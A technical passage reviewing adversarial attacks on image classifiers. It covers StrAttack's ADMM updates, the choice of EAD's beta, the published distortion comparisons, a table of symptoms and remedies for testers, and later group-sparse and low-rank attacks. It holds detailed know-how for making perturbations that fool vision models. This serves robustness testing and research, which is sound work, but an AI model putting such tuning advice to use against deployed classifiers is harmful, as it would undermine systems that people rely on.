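The function h(w) is 0 if w satisfies the limits on pixel values and on ε, and infinite otherwise. So z is used for the classifier, δ for the overall distortion, y for the group penalty and w for the limits.

The copies need not agree during the run. ADMM adds a penalty of ρ/2 times the squared distance between z and each of the others, together with three vectors of multipliers, u for δ, v for y and s for w. The function to minimise at each stage, called the augmented Lagrangian, is

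L = c · f(x₀ + z, t) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ · g(y) + h(w)
 + u·(δ − z) + v·(y − z) + s·(w − z)
 + (ρ/2)(‖δ − z‖₂² + ‖y − z‖₂² + ‖w − z‖₂²)

An iteration first minimises L over δ, w and y with z fixed, then over z with the other three fixed, and then updates the multipliers:

u ← u + ρ(δ − z), v ← v + ρ(y − z), s ← s + ρ(w − z)

Each multiplier is thus a running total of how far its copy has been from z.

While z is fixed, no term in L connects δ, w and y, so a program can compute all three at once. Each has its own target to stay close to: a = z − u/ρ for δ, b = z − s/ρ for w, and q = z − v/ρ for y. (Xu and colleagues write c for q, but c is already the weight on the loss.) The exact solutions are short:

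- δ = ρ/(ρ + 2γ) · a. With ρ and γ both at 1, this is a third of a. An L1 distortion term would turn this step into soft thresholding and leave the other steps as they are.
- w is b with each entry moved to the nearest permitted value, between the larger of −x₀ and −ε and the smaller of 1 − x₀ and ε. If ε is 0.5, a pixel at 0.95 can fall by 0.5 or rise by 0.05.
- y is q after block soft thresholding, which for each group G is y_G = max(0, 1 − τ/(ρ‖q_G‖₂)) · q_G.

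The proof in the appendix mistakenly has *a* in place of *b* in the final formula for *w*, which matters to anyone programming from it. The formula in the main text is correct.

### Block soft thresholding

Soft thresholding, as in EAD, compares each entry with the threshold. The block version compares the L2 length of the whole group with the threshold τ/ρ. It sets a group at or below the threshold to zero and shortens any other group by the threshold, keeping the entries in proportion. Here is the effect of a threshold of 0.1 on three groups of four entries:

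| Group | L2 length | Block thresholding | Entry-wise thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.08, 0, 0) | 0.10 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0.30, 0.40, 0.02, 0) | 0.50 | (0.24, 0.32, 0.016, 0) | (0.20, 0.30, 0, 0) |
| (0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09) | 0.18 | (0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Group thresholding multiplies the group (0.30, 0.40, 0.02, 0) by about 0.8, so the 0.02 entry shrinks but stays nonzero, whereas entry-wise thresholding sets it to zero. The group of four equal entries also stays nonzero, although entry-wise thresholding would set all four to zero.

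Within a group that remains nonzero, nothing pushes small changes to zero, so a perturbation that changes few groups can still change many entries if the groups are large. On ImageNet, StrAttack changes an average of 52,328 entries, enough to fill 103 of the 529 groups, so the "few regions" can cover about a fifth of the image.

### The step for z

The remaining copy, z, has to reduce the classifier's loss while staying near δ, w and y. No formula minimises a neural network's loss exactly. Xu and colleagues therefore linearise it, replacing the loss with its tangent at the current z, and add a term (η/2)‖new z − z‖₂² so that z does not move far from the point where the tangent is accurate. The result is a quadratic problem with the solution

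new z = [ η·z + ρ(a′ + b′ + q′) − ∇ ] / (η + 3ρ)

Here ∇ is the gradient of c · f at x₀ + z, and the primed quantities use the copies that the iteration has just computed:

a′ = δ + u/ρ, b′ = w + s/ρ, q′ = y + v/ρ

The new z is a weighted average of its old value and three targets, shifted by the classifier's gradient. In iteration k the weight η is 5√k, so later steps are shorter. Each iteration needs one gradient for this update, and the rest is simple arithmetic.

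The primes matter. The paper's formula for this step with non-overlapping groups omits them and prints the unprimed a, b and c, although the derivation just before it and the appendix's version for overlapping groups both have them. Putting the unprimed quantities into the formula gives

new z = z − (u + v + s + ∇) / (η + 3ρ)

The misprinted formula omits the new δ, w and y and gives the multipliers the wrong sign. If y has stayed below z for several iterations, v is negative. The correct formula then moves z down towards y, but the misprinted one moves it up, away from y. The released code uses the primed sums.

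A small case shows how the parts work together. Suppose that a group has only one entry, that the loss pushes it upwards with a constant strength of c·g = 2.4, and that ρ = 1, γ = 1, τ = 2 and ε = 0.5. The exact solution is (2.4 − 2)/2, or 0.2. Starting from zero, ADMM proceeds as follows:

| Iteration | q, before thresholding | y, after thresholding | New z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
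| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.66 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 2.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

After this, y and z both fall slowly towards 0.2. The threshold of 2 is more than any pixel can change, but the entry passes it at the fifth iteration because v accumulates the gap between y and z. Small steps do not add up this way in EAD. With a push of only 1.5, q would pass the threshold briefly but then settle below it, at 1.5, and y would end at zero.

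The threshold contains ρ, but the solution does not depend on it, because ρ cancels from the conditions the copies satisfy once they agree, leaving only c, γ and τ. Changing ρ is therefore safer than changing EAD's learning rate, which alters the effective L1 weight. However, ρ still affects the outcome of a real run. Xu and colleagues found that a larger ρ can speed up convergence but usually increases distortion, which is unsurprising for a non-convex loss and a limited number of iterations.

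For theoretical support, they cite a 2017 proof that linearised ADMM converges on non-convex problems. I would not rely much on this proof, because proofs of this sort usually require a smooth loss, and the Carlini-Wagner loss is not smooth where the strongest competing label changes or where the loss reaches its floor. Even where such a proof applies, it guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the smallest perturbation.

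### Which copy to keep

Only y contains exact zeros. The gradient changes almost every entry of z, and δ is a scaled-down version of its target, so neither has groups that are entirely zero. The released code therefore checks after every iteration whether x₀ + y is classified as the target label, and keeps the successful perturbation with the lowest L2 distortion.

Because only w is clipped, x₀ + y can contain pixel values below 0 or above 1 while the copies still differ. The refinement described below clips its result, but Xu and colleagues' code accepts the refined image only if it fools the classifier with less L2 distortion than the best image so far. If the refinement brings no improvement, the program can output an image with invalid pixel values. Like the EAD ports, the code measures success on unrounded values, and when it saves an image it truncates each value to a whole level without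 clipping first. A tester therefore has to clip and round the output before rechecking the label.

### Overlapping groups

The groups overlap when the stride is smaller than the mask. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues also tried 3×3 masks with a stride of 2, so neighbouring groups share a row or column of pixels and some pixels belong to four groups. The threshold formula for y then no longer applies, because a shared entry would have to shrink by several different factors.

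Their solution is to give every group its own full-size copy of y, with its own multipliers. Each copy applies the threshold to one group and leaves the other entries alone, and the step for z averages over all the copies:

new z = [ η·z + ρ(a′ + b′ + Σ q′ᵢ) − ∇ ] / (η + 2ρ + PQ·ρ)

Overlapping groups require PQ times as much storage for y. On CIFAR-10, with the number of groups rounded down to 15×15, y becomes 225 copies of 3,072 entries, or 691,200 numbers, which is manageable. On ImageNet, 13×13 masks with a stride of 6 would make 2,304 groups, and y would need 618 million numbers, or about 2.5 gigabytes in single precision. The multipliers would need as much again. Xu and colleagues report results with overlapping groups only for the two small datasets.

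Most of this storage is unnecessary. Outside its own group, copy i is z − vᵢ/ρ, and adding vᵢ/ρ back to form q′ᵢ gives the old z. These entries are redundant, so a program could store each copy only inside its group, which takes 6,075 numbers on CIFAR-10. The redundant entries also slow the attack, because each one keeps the new z closer to the old z. With the published ρ and η, the first step on CIFAR-10 divides the gradient by 232, compared with at most 11 if the redundant entries were removed.

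In the published tests, the attack changed more entries with overlapping groups than with non-overlapping ones, though still far fewer than the Carlini-Wagner attack did. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to each shared region being controlled by at least two groups. But the overlapping groups also used 3×3 masks instead of 2×2, so the effect of overlap cannot be separated from that of mask size.

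The released code handles only non-overlapping masks. It still runs if the stride is smaller than the mask size, but each shared entry keeps whatever value the last group wrote to it, which solves neither problem. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead handles overlapping groups with an attack called ATOS, which uses a smooth approximation of L0.

### Refining a fixed pattern

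The group penalty does two jobs. It selects the groups to change, and it also shrinks the changes in the groups that it selects, as the factor of 0.8 in the example shows. The shrinking is of no use once the selection is over. StrAttack therefore finishes with a refinement step that fixes the pattern of unchanged entries, drops the group penalty and optimises the remaining entries again:

minimise c · f(x₀ + δ, t) + γ‖δ‖₂², with the same limits as before, and δᵢ = 0 wherever |δ*ᵢ| ≤ σ

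Here δ* is the perturbation from the first stage and σ is a small tolerance. Xu and colleagues print the condition as δ*ᵢ ≤ σ, without the absolute value. That version would freeze every entry the attack darkened, however large the change. The released code uses the absolute value.

ADMM also solves this problem, with only two copies of the perturbation. The δ-step scales its target by ρ/(ρ + 2γ), clips it to the permitted range and sets the frozen entries to zero. The z-step uses the earlier formula with one target instead of three, so the divisor is η + ρ. Since the procedure needs only a starting perturbation and a pattern, it can refine the output of any other attack.

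Xu and colleagues set σ at the 3% quantile of the non-zero changes, which freezes only the smallest 3% of them. They report that the attack could successfully re-optimise 73% of the solutions under the fixed pattern, and they present this as evidence that the refinement works. But the other 27% failed after losing only their smallest changes. One likely reason is that with the confidence κ at 0, the first stage stops at the border between two labels, where removing even tiny changes can undo the attack. The optimiser may also have missed solutions that exist.

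The code applies the cut-off more aggressively than the paper's description suggests. It recomputes the 3% in each of eight rounds, so an image that improves every time can lose a fifth or more of its changed entries. It also computes one cut-off for the whole batch, so the pattern of one image depends on which others are processed with it, unless the batch size is 1.

Deleting small changes works much worse when the attack was not optimised for it. When Xu and colleagues removed the smallest changes from Carlini-Wagner perturbations until L0 matched StrAttack's, only 6.7% of the images still fooled the classifier. This shows that Carlini-Wagner perturbations depend on their many faint changes. It is weaker evidence about the value of groups, because StrAttack's perturbations were re-optimised and the truncated ones were not. A fairer comparison would have refined both, keeping each one's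 pattern of changes fixed.

### Published settings and the code's defaults

The settings that Xu and colleagues recommend differ from the defaults in their code:

| Setting | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, penalty on disagreement | 1 | 15 |
| τ, weight on the group penalty | 2 | 3 |
| γ, weight on squared L2 | 1 | 2 |
| η at the first iteration | 5 | 5 |
| c, weight on the loss | 0.5 on MNIST, 0.25 on CIFAR-10, 2.5 on ImageNet | search starting from 1 |
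| σ, refinement tolerance | 3% quantile | 3% quantile, recomputed each round |

If the loss is linear, a group changes only if the vector of its effects on the logit margin is longer than τ/c, which is 4 on MNIST, 8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet with the paper's values. The code searches for c separately for each image, as EAD does, but multiplies it by five instead of ten until the attack succeeds.

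The code of Xu and colleagues also doubles the effective weight on the squared L2 term, from the default γ of 2 to 4. Its z-step gives the δ copy a weight of 2ρ where the paper has ρ, but its δ-step is unchanged, which doubles the L2 weight at the point where the copies agree. When c is left to the search, the balance between concentrating the change and keeping it small depends on the ratio of τ to γ. That ratio is 2 in the paper and 0.75 in the code once the doubling is counted, so the default attack favours sparse groups much less than the published settings do. Setting τ to 2 and γ to 0.5 in the released code gives the paper's balance.

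## Setting the penalties and reading the distortion figures

EAD and StrAttack reduce one measure of a perturbation largely by increasing others, and the penalty weights control this trade-off. The published figures date from 2017 and 2018 and come from small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (the CIFAR-10 network of Xu and colleagues labels about 80% of images correctly) and from Inception v3 for ImageNet. They are out of date as a record of how little distortion an attack needs. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, ranks two later methods, APGD and PDPGD, highest for L1. The trade-offs between the norms are still a useful guide to setting up either attack.

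### What EAD gives up for a small L1

Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using β = 0.001. With random target labels, all three attacks below succeeded every time:

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Equal changes with the same L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.03 | 108,000 entries by 0.0021 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 69.47 | 1.563 | 0.238 | 2,000 entries by 0.035 |
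| EAD, L1 rule | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 | 660 entries by 0.062 |

The last column restates the norms as k entries that all change by the same amount d, where d = L2²/L1 and k = (L1/L2)². The values are approximate because they use average norms. The paper doesn't report L0 for EAD, but the L0 of any perturbation is at least (L1/L2)² and may be much higher.

Compared with the Carlini-Wagner attack, EAD with the elastic-net rule lowers L1 by 70%, but L2 more than doubles and the largest change to a pixel value grows from about 8 levels to 61 on the 8-bit scale. The L1 rule lowers L1 by 82%, with a largest change of 75 levels. The reduction is smaller when the target label is hard to reach. Under the L1 rule, EAD's L1 is 86% below Carlini-Wagner's in the best case (22.11 against 157.3) and 70% below it in the worst case (100 against 330.3), where EAD's largest change averages 108 levels.

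Rounding affects the three attacks differently. A change of 0.0021 is just over half a level, so saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase many of the Carlini-Wagner changes and enlarge others. Rounding would barely alter the typical EAD changes, which are about 9 and 16 levels. Comparing saved files could therefore give different results.

Chen and colleagues report that EAD reduces L1 distortion on ImageNet by 87%, but they compare it with a weak baseline, the L1 form of the iterative fast gradient method. That method's average L1 was 526.4, more than twice that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which does not try to minimise L1. The method also succeeded on only 77% of images. The search for its perturbation size stopped at an L1 of 1,000, so any image that needed more counted as a failure and was left out of the average.

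Distortion averages that count only successful attacks can be misleading. In the same comparison, the single-step fast gradient method has a lower average L1 (61) than EAD's elastic-net rule (69.47), but its success rate was 1%.

Raw norms also depend on image size. The Carlini-Wagner attack's average L1 distortion was 22.46 on MNIST, 13.62 on CIFAR-10 and 232.2 on ImageNet. Dividing by the number of entries in each image gives 0.029, 0.0044 and 0.0009, so ImageNet was the easiest to attack and MNIST the hardest.

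### Choosing β

Chen and colleagues chose β = 0.001 because it considerably reduced L1 distortion on MNIST and CIFAR-10 while, in their view, keeping L2 and L∞ comparable to those of an attack with no L1 penalty. L2 did remain comparable on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, L2 rose by 28% and L∞ more than doubled. They published no comparison of β values for ImageNet.

The same β has a stronger effect on larger images because the changes there are smaller to begin with. The typical change in a Carlini-Wagner perturbation, calculated as L2²/L1, is 0.17 on MNIST, 0.011 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0021 on ImageNet. Here are the elastic-net rule's results, with each norm given as a multiple of Carlini-Wagner's:

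| Dataset | β | β as a share of the typical change | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.9% | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 5.8% | 0.60 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 8.9% | 0.60 | 1.28 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 47% | 0.30 | 2.22 | 7.9 |

On the two small datasets, setting β to a similar share of L2²/L1 gave similar results, although the values of β differed tenfold. A tester can therefore run the Carlini-Wagner attack on a few dozen images, calculate this ratio, and start with β at 5% to 10% of it. For Inception v3, β would be 0.0001 to 0.0002, well below the published setting. If the pattern carries over, L1 would fall by about 40% and L2 would rise by a quarter.

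That is an extrapolation from two small networks, and it fails when β is a larger share of the typical change. On CIFAR-10, a β of 0.005 is 44% of the typical change, but the L1 distortion was still 0.62 times that of Carlini-Wagner, compared with 0.30 times on ImageNet. The extrapolation also assumes that the code uses β alone as the threshold, starts with a step size of 0.01 and runs for 1,000 iterations.

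Raising β further can backfire. This is the CIFAR-10 sweep under the L1 rule:

| β | L1, average case | L2, average case | L∞, average case | L1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11.03 | 0.400 | 0.052 | 16.03 |
| 0.0001 | 7.70 | 0.472 | 0.089 | 11.70 |
| 0.001 | 6.13 | 0.617 | 0.171 | 8.99 |
| 0.005 | 5.15 | 0.894 | 0.372 | 7.98 |
| 0.01 | 5.28 | 0.958 | 0.417 | 8.44 |
| 0.05 | 6.57 | 1.234 | 0.573 | 12.81 |

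Raising β up to 0.005 lowers L1 but raises L2 and L∞. Raising it further has no benefit, and between 0.005 and 0.05, L1 rises by 27%, L2 by 38%, L∞ by 54% and the worst-case L1 by 60%. On MNIST, the average L1 under this rule levels off at about 11.6, by which point the largest change to a pixel is almost from black to white.

Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinking and thresholding. The size of the steps probably explains much of it. Once the loss is at its floor, thresholding reduces the change to each entry by β at every iteration. That is about a quarter of a level when β is 0.001, but nearly 13 levels when β is 0.05. A reduction that large is likely to lose the target label in one step, skipping any smaller perturbation that would have worked.

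Large values of β are used in practice. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) includes EAD runs with β at 0.05, and the widely used attack library Foolbox defaults to 0.01 with the elastic-net rule. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 under that rule lowered L1 by only 1%, but increased L2 by 48% and doubled L∞. The same change was more useful on MNIST, where it lowered L1 by 22% and increased L2 by 20%. Foolbox runs up to 10,000 steps per round instead of 1,000, so its exact figures will differ.

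Foolbox enables early stopping by default. According to its documentation, this option ends a round at the first adversarial image. The round would then end before the attack could shrink the perturbation, so a tester who wants the smallest distortion should switch early stopping off.

### Least elastic-net loss or least L1

Replacing the elastic-net selection rule with the L1 rule at β = 0.001 changed the average norms as follows:

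| Dataset | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −19% | +10% | +29% |
| CIFAR-10 | −26% | +22% | +75% |
| ImageNet | −41% | +2% | +23% |

On ImageNet, the L1 rule barely increases L2 distortion. As on MNIST, the elastic-net score comes almost entirely from the squared L2 term (about 2.44, against 0.07 from L1), so when candidates have nearly the same L2, selecting by that score can easily return one with a much larger L1 than necessary.

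The L1 rule with a small β often gives lower distortion than the elastic-net rule with a larger one. On CIFAR-10, the L1 rule at β = 0.0001 has lower L1, L2 and L∞ (7.70, 0.472 and 0.089) than the elastic-net rule at the published 0.001 (8.18, 0.502 and 0.097). On MNIST, the L1 rule at 0.001 is slightly lower on all three norms than the elastic-net rule at 0.005. For a tester who wants sparser changes, switching to the L1 rule is therefore a better first step than raising β. The elastic-net rule is safer when a few large changes would be a problem, for example when the test has an L∞ limit.

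In Torchattacks, a programmer can try both rules in one run by keeping the best image under each. The search lowers c after any success, whatever the image's score, so it would follow the same path under either rule. IBM's *EAD-Attack*, the original code, archived in July 2024, instead offers the rules as separate attacks.

### What StrAttack's sparsity costs

Xu and colleagues made 9,000 adversarial images per attack on each of the small datasets and 900 on ImageNet. These are their average-case results, in which both attacks always succeeded:

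| Dataset and attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 |
| MNIST, StrAttack | 119 | 18.05 | 2.16 | 0.470 |
| MNIST, StrAttack with overlap | 157 | 16.2 | 1.95 | 0.508 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack | 487 | 7.13 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack with overlap | 562 | 7.05 | 0.328 | 0.047 |
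| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

StrAttack changed between a sixth and a quarter as many entries as the Carlini-Wagner attack. It changed 15% of an image's entries on MNIST, 16% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the number varied widely with the target label, from 14,462 entries in the best case to 80,722 in the worst.

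The ImageNet counts include changes too small to store in an 8-bit file, where every changed entry differs by at least one level. In such a file, 52,328 changed entries would have an L1 of at least 205, but the published L1 is 152. The Carlini-Wagner count is inflated much more. Its average L1 is 198, so at most about 101,000 of its 263,140 changed entries can have moved by half a level or more, and the rest would round back to their original values. It is unknown how much of the fivefold gap would remain after rounding.

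Xu and colleagues claim that StrAttack achieves this sparsity without losing performance on L1, L2 or L∞. L1 is lower on all three datasets, but on ImageNet L2 rises by 56% and L∞ rises to two and a half times its former value. They acknowledge that Carlini-Wagner often has the lower L2, since that attack minimises it directly. They also claim that StrAttack beats the other attacks on L∞ on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but in their table for CIFAR-10, StrAttack's L∞ is higher than Carlini-Wagner's in the best case (0.031 against 0.019), the average case (0.050 against 0.036) and the worst case (0.075 against 0.054).

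StrAttack's lower L∞ on MNIST may come from the limit ε of 0.5, which many images seem to have reached in the worst case. With overlapping groups, its worst-case L∞ was 0.653, so those runs must have had a looser limit. Its advantage over Carlini-Wagner, whose worst-case L∞ was 0.664, nearly disappeared in those runs. In the best case, the overlapping version was slightly worse (0.401 against 0.397).

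Small differences in L2 are also unreliable. StrAttack with overlapping groups had a lower L2 on CIFAR-10 than the Carlini-Wagner attack, both on average and in the best case (0.169 against 0.178). Adding a penalty cannot lower the smallest possible L2, so the Carlini-Wagner runs must not have reached their optimum. Random targets cannot explain the best-case gap, because both attacks tried every wrong label.

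### Choosing the group size

Xu and colleagues report one non-overlapping mask size for each dataset, so there is no published sweep of mask sizes. Their masks are 4% to 7% of the image's width. For a classifier that takes 224×224 images, 14×14 and 16×16 masks fall within that range.

The mask size sets a lower limit on how concentrated the change can be. With 507 entries per group, the best-case perturbations on ImageNet need at least 29 of the 529 groups, and the worst-case ones need at least 160. A smaller mask can follow an object's edge more closely but allows the changes to scatter, while a larger mask produces compact patches that include many entries with little influence on the label.

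Because enlarging the mask weakens the group penalty, τ should change with it. If every entry in a group has the same effect e on the logit margin, the group changes only if

e > τ / (c · √entries)

With the paper's settings, this threshold is 2 on MNIST, 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.036 on ImageNet. Keeping it the same when the mask's side grows from r to r′ pixels requires multiplying τ by r′/r. If τ is 2 for 13×13 masks, it should be about 2.5 for 16×16 masks and about 4.9 for 32×32 masks. If the code searches for c, τ should change relative to γ, the weight on squared L2, because the search can offset a change that scales both by the same factor.

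The overlapping runs, which used 3×3 masks, give a little evidence about the effect of mask size. On MNIST, L0 rose by 32% while L1 and L2 each fell by about 10%. On CIFAR-10, L0 rose by 15% and L2 fell by 7%. This fits the pattern that letting the attack change more of the image lowers the total distortion, though the different treatment of overlap and the apparently looser ε may explain part of the difference.

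### How much the 6.7% result shows

Only 6.7% of Carlini-Wagner attacks still succeeded after truncation to StrAttack's L0. A low rate was likely even if the deleted changes mattered little, because with κ at 0 the images lie at the border between two labels, and deleting almost any helpful change makes the attack fail.

Enlarging the remaining changes might restore the target label, and for a linear loss the published norms are enough to estimate the distortion required. The Carlini-Wagner solution changes each entry in proportion to its effect on the logit margin per unit of change, so the entry's contribution to the margin is proportional to the square of its change. Deleting entries therefore removes the same share of the margin as of the squared L2 norm.

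On ImageNet that share cannot be very large. Let t be the smallest change among the 52,328 largest entries. These entries account for at least 52,328t of the total L1 of 198, and no deleted entry is larger than t. The deleted part of the squared L2 is therefore at most

t · (198 − 52,328t)

This expression is at most 0.187, or 41% of the total squared L2 of 0.461. At least 59% of the margin remains, and multiplying the remaining changes by 1.7 would more than restore the lost margin. L2 would then be at most 0.88, compared with 1.06 for StrAttack.

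So if the loss were linear, truncating a Carlini-Wagner perturbation and enlarging what remains would match StrAttack's L0 with a smaller L2. Real networks are not linear, and the calculation treats average norms as if they came from one image, so the result could differ. Still, the 6.7% figure does not establish that the faint changes in Carlini-Wagner perturbations are necessary. It also does not test the effect of grouping, because the changes in the enlarged perturbation could be scattered anywhere.

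### EAD and StrAttack side by side

Xu and colleagues did not include EAD in their distortion table, so the only comparison available from the two original papers is indirect. These are the average L1 figures, with the reduction from each paper's own Carlini-Wagner result in brackets:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner (Chen and colleagues) | EAD, elastic-net rule | EAD, L1 rule | Carlini-Wagner (Xu and colleagues) | StrAttack |
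|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22.46 | 17.4 (23%) | 14.11 (37%) | 21.3 | 18.05 (15%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.62 | 8.18 (40%) | 6.07 (55%) | 12.1 | 7.13 (41%) |
| ImageNet | 232.2 | 69.47 (70%) | 40.9 (82%) | 198 | 152 (23%) |

The percentages are safer to compare than the raw values, since the Carlini-Wagner results differ between the two papers by 5% on MNIST, 11% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. Each group drew its own random images and targets, and Xu and colleagues trained their own networks for the small datasets. Results also vary within one paper, as Chen and colleagues list average L1 values of 6.066 and 6.127 for the same CIFAR-10 setting in two tables. Random variation would typically be about three times as large on ImageNet, which was tested with 100 photographs instead of 1,000 images.

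EAD with the L1 rule reduces L1 distortion the most on every dataset, which is unsurprising because StrAttack does not penalise L1. On ImageNet, StrAttack increases the other norms less. Its L2 distortion is 1.6 times Carlini-Wagner's and its L∞ distortion is 2.5 times, compared with 2.2 and 8 times for EAD with the elastic-net rule.

Comparing the attacks at equal L1 reductions is fairer, and neither is consistently better. On CIFAR-10, StrAttack and EAD with the elastic-net rule at β = 0.001 both lower L1 by about 40%, but L2 rises by 2% for StrAttack and 28% for EAD. On MNIST, EAD with the elastic-net rule at β = 0.0005 matches StrAttack's 15% L1 reduction, and L2 rises by 1% for EAD and 14% for StrAttack. StrAttack's figures benefit from a refinement step that EAD lacks, and on CIFAR-10 probably also from a Carlini-Wagner baseline that was not fully optimized. A proper comparison would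 run both attacks on the same images and targets, refine both results, and count changed entries after rounding.

### Symptoms of bad settings

Some symptoms come from how a program handles batches. Torchattacks sums the loss over the whole batch to decide whether to stop a round early, so a round can continue after some images have stopped improving, or end for every image because one image's loss rose. When κ is above 0, it also applies the confidence margin to the labels of every image in the batch at once, so an image can count as a success with a lead smaller than κ.

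| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 and L∞ all rise as β rises | The threshold removes too much at each iteration | Divide β by 5 or 10 |
| Changing β makes almost no difference | The code uses the tanh substitution, or a threshold of αβ with a small β | Use soft thresholding, and with a threshold of αβ try a weight of about 0.1 |
| EAD returns the original image in the first rounds | The starting c is too small for any entry to pass the threshold | Start c between 0.1 and 1, or lower β |
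| A few entries change by 60 levels or more | β is too large for the dataset, or the L1 rule is choosing extreme candidates | Set β from L2²/L1, then try the elastic-net rule |
| Average distortion is low, but so is the success rate | The average leaves out the difficult images | Compare attacks only on images where both succeed, and report the success rates |
| StrAttack changes almost every group | τ is too low for the mask size, or c is too high | Raise τ relative to γ, or lower c |
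| StrAttack leaves every group unchanged | τ is too high, or c is too low | Lower τ, or let the search raise c |
| StrAttack's changes collect along the right or bottom edge | The mask does not divide the image exactly | Choose a mask size that does |
| Many StrAttack changes equal ε | The limit on single changes is too tight | Raise ε, or report it with the results |
| The saved image has its old label again | Rounding removed small changes | Round before checking success, and raise κ slightly |
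| Results depend on the batch size | Images in a batch share a stopping rule, a margin or a refinement cut-off | Use a batch of one, and switch off early stopping |

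## Later methods for sparse regions and other shapes

StrAttack divides the image into a fixed grid. Its penalty also shrinks every change it keeps, so the result needs refining afterwards. Later attacks replace that penalty. The homotopy attack counts changed groups, and FWnucl favours low-rank perturbations. GSE grows regions around the first pixels that change. Sparse-PGD places a set number of predefined shapes, and ATOS uses a smooth count of overlapping windows.

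### Counting changed groups

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, add a fixed amount to the objective for every group that contains a change:

minimise f(x₀ + δ, t) + λ‖δ‖₂,₀, with every entry of x₀ + δ between 0 and 1, and no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute value

Here ‖δ‖₂,₀ is the number of groups whose L2 length is not zero. For targeted attacks, f is the cross-entropy, which falls as the target label's probability rises. The limit ε is 0.05, a tenth of the limit in StrAttack's code. This is about 13 levels in an 8-bit file.

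The proximal step for this count has a short formula. Let s be the perturbation after a gradient step of size 1/L, and let r be s with every entry clipped to its permitted range. Then for each group G

δ_G = r_G if ‖s_G‖₂² − ‖r_G − s_G‖₂² is greater than 2λ/L, and 0 otherwise

In the earlier group of two entries, the gradient step proposes changes of 0.30 and 0.40, but the second pixel can rise by only 0.20. Ignoring ε, the left-hand side is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. If 2λ/L is smaller than that, the group keeps changes of 0.30 and 0.20. StrAttack's penalty would have reduced the first change to about 0.225, a value that took a joint calculation to find. A penalty that counts changed groups is the same whatever the size of the changes, so clipping one entry does not affect the others. The attack therefore needs neither ADMM's separate copies nor a refinement step to undo the shrinking.

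The optimiser is a non-monotone accelerated proximal gradient method, which Li and Lin published in 2015. Like FISTA, it extrapolates from the last two solutions before taking a proximal step. It accepts the result only if the objective has fallen far enough, and otherwise takes an ordinary step from the current solution. "Non-monotone" means that the objective may occasionally rise, which is possible because the method compares it with an average of earlier values.

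A homotopy method solves a series of gradually changing problems, starting each from the previous solution. This attack starts with λ so high that the first step barely changes the image. If the perturbation doesn't fool the classifier, the attack lowers λ and continues from the current perturbation. It also limits how many non-zero entries each round can add. When the existing changes average well below ε, it optimises those entries further before adding many more.

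In an entry-wise test on ImageNet, most of the attack's gain in sparsity came from limiting new entries and further optimising existing ones, rather than from the falling λ it is named after. The falling λ alone gave an average L0 of 16,343, worse than the 13,582 from the same optimiser with a binary search for λ. The complete attack reached 2,889.

Zhu and colleagues report 43% fewer changes on CIFAR-10 and 75% fewer on ImageNet than GreedyFool, an earlier sparse attack, but those figures are also for the entry-wise version. The group-wise version succeeded on every image and changed an average of 5.5 of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 of 423 on ImageNet. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) describes these groups as superpixels, which are irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

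The share of groups understates how much of the image changed. On CIFAR-10, 7% of the groups contained 502 changed entries, or 16% of the image. On ImageNet, 2% of the groups contained 7,711, or 2.9%. The changed superpixels must therefore have been at least 2.4 times the average size on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 times on ImageNet. This is probably because a large superpixel adds no more to the penalty than a small one but gives the attack more entries to change. Multiplying λ by the number of pixels in each group would remove this advantage, and the formula would still apply to each group separately.

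On CIFAR-10, the homotopy attack's average L0 was slightly above the 487 that Xu and colleagues had reported for StrAttack on a similar network, and its L1 and L2 (19.4 and 0.881) were both more than twice StrAttack's. On ImageNet, where both groups attacked Inception v3, the homotopy attack changed a seventh as many entries as StrAttack but had over three times the L2.

### Low-rank perturbations

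Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang developed a different kind of structured attack from 2020 onwards. They treat each colour channel of the perturbation as a matrix and limit its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column u and a row v, and the singular values are the strengths of those patterns. An L1 limit favours few non-zero entries, and in the same way a nuclear-norm limit favours few patterns, which means a matrix of low rank. The untargeted problem is

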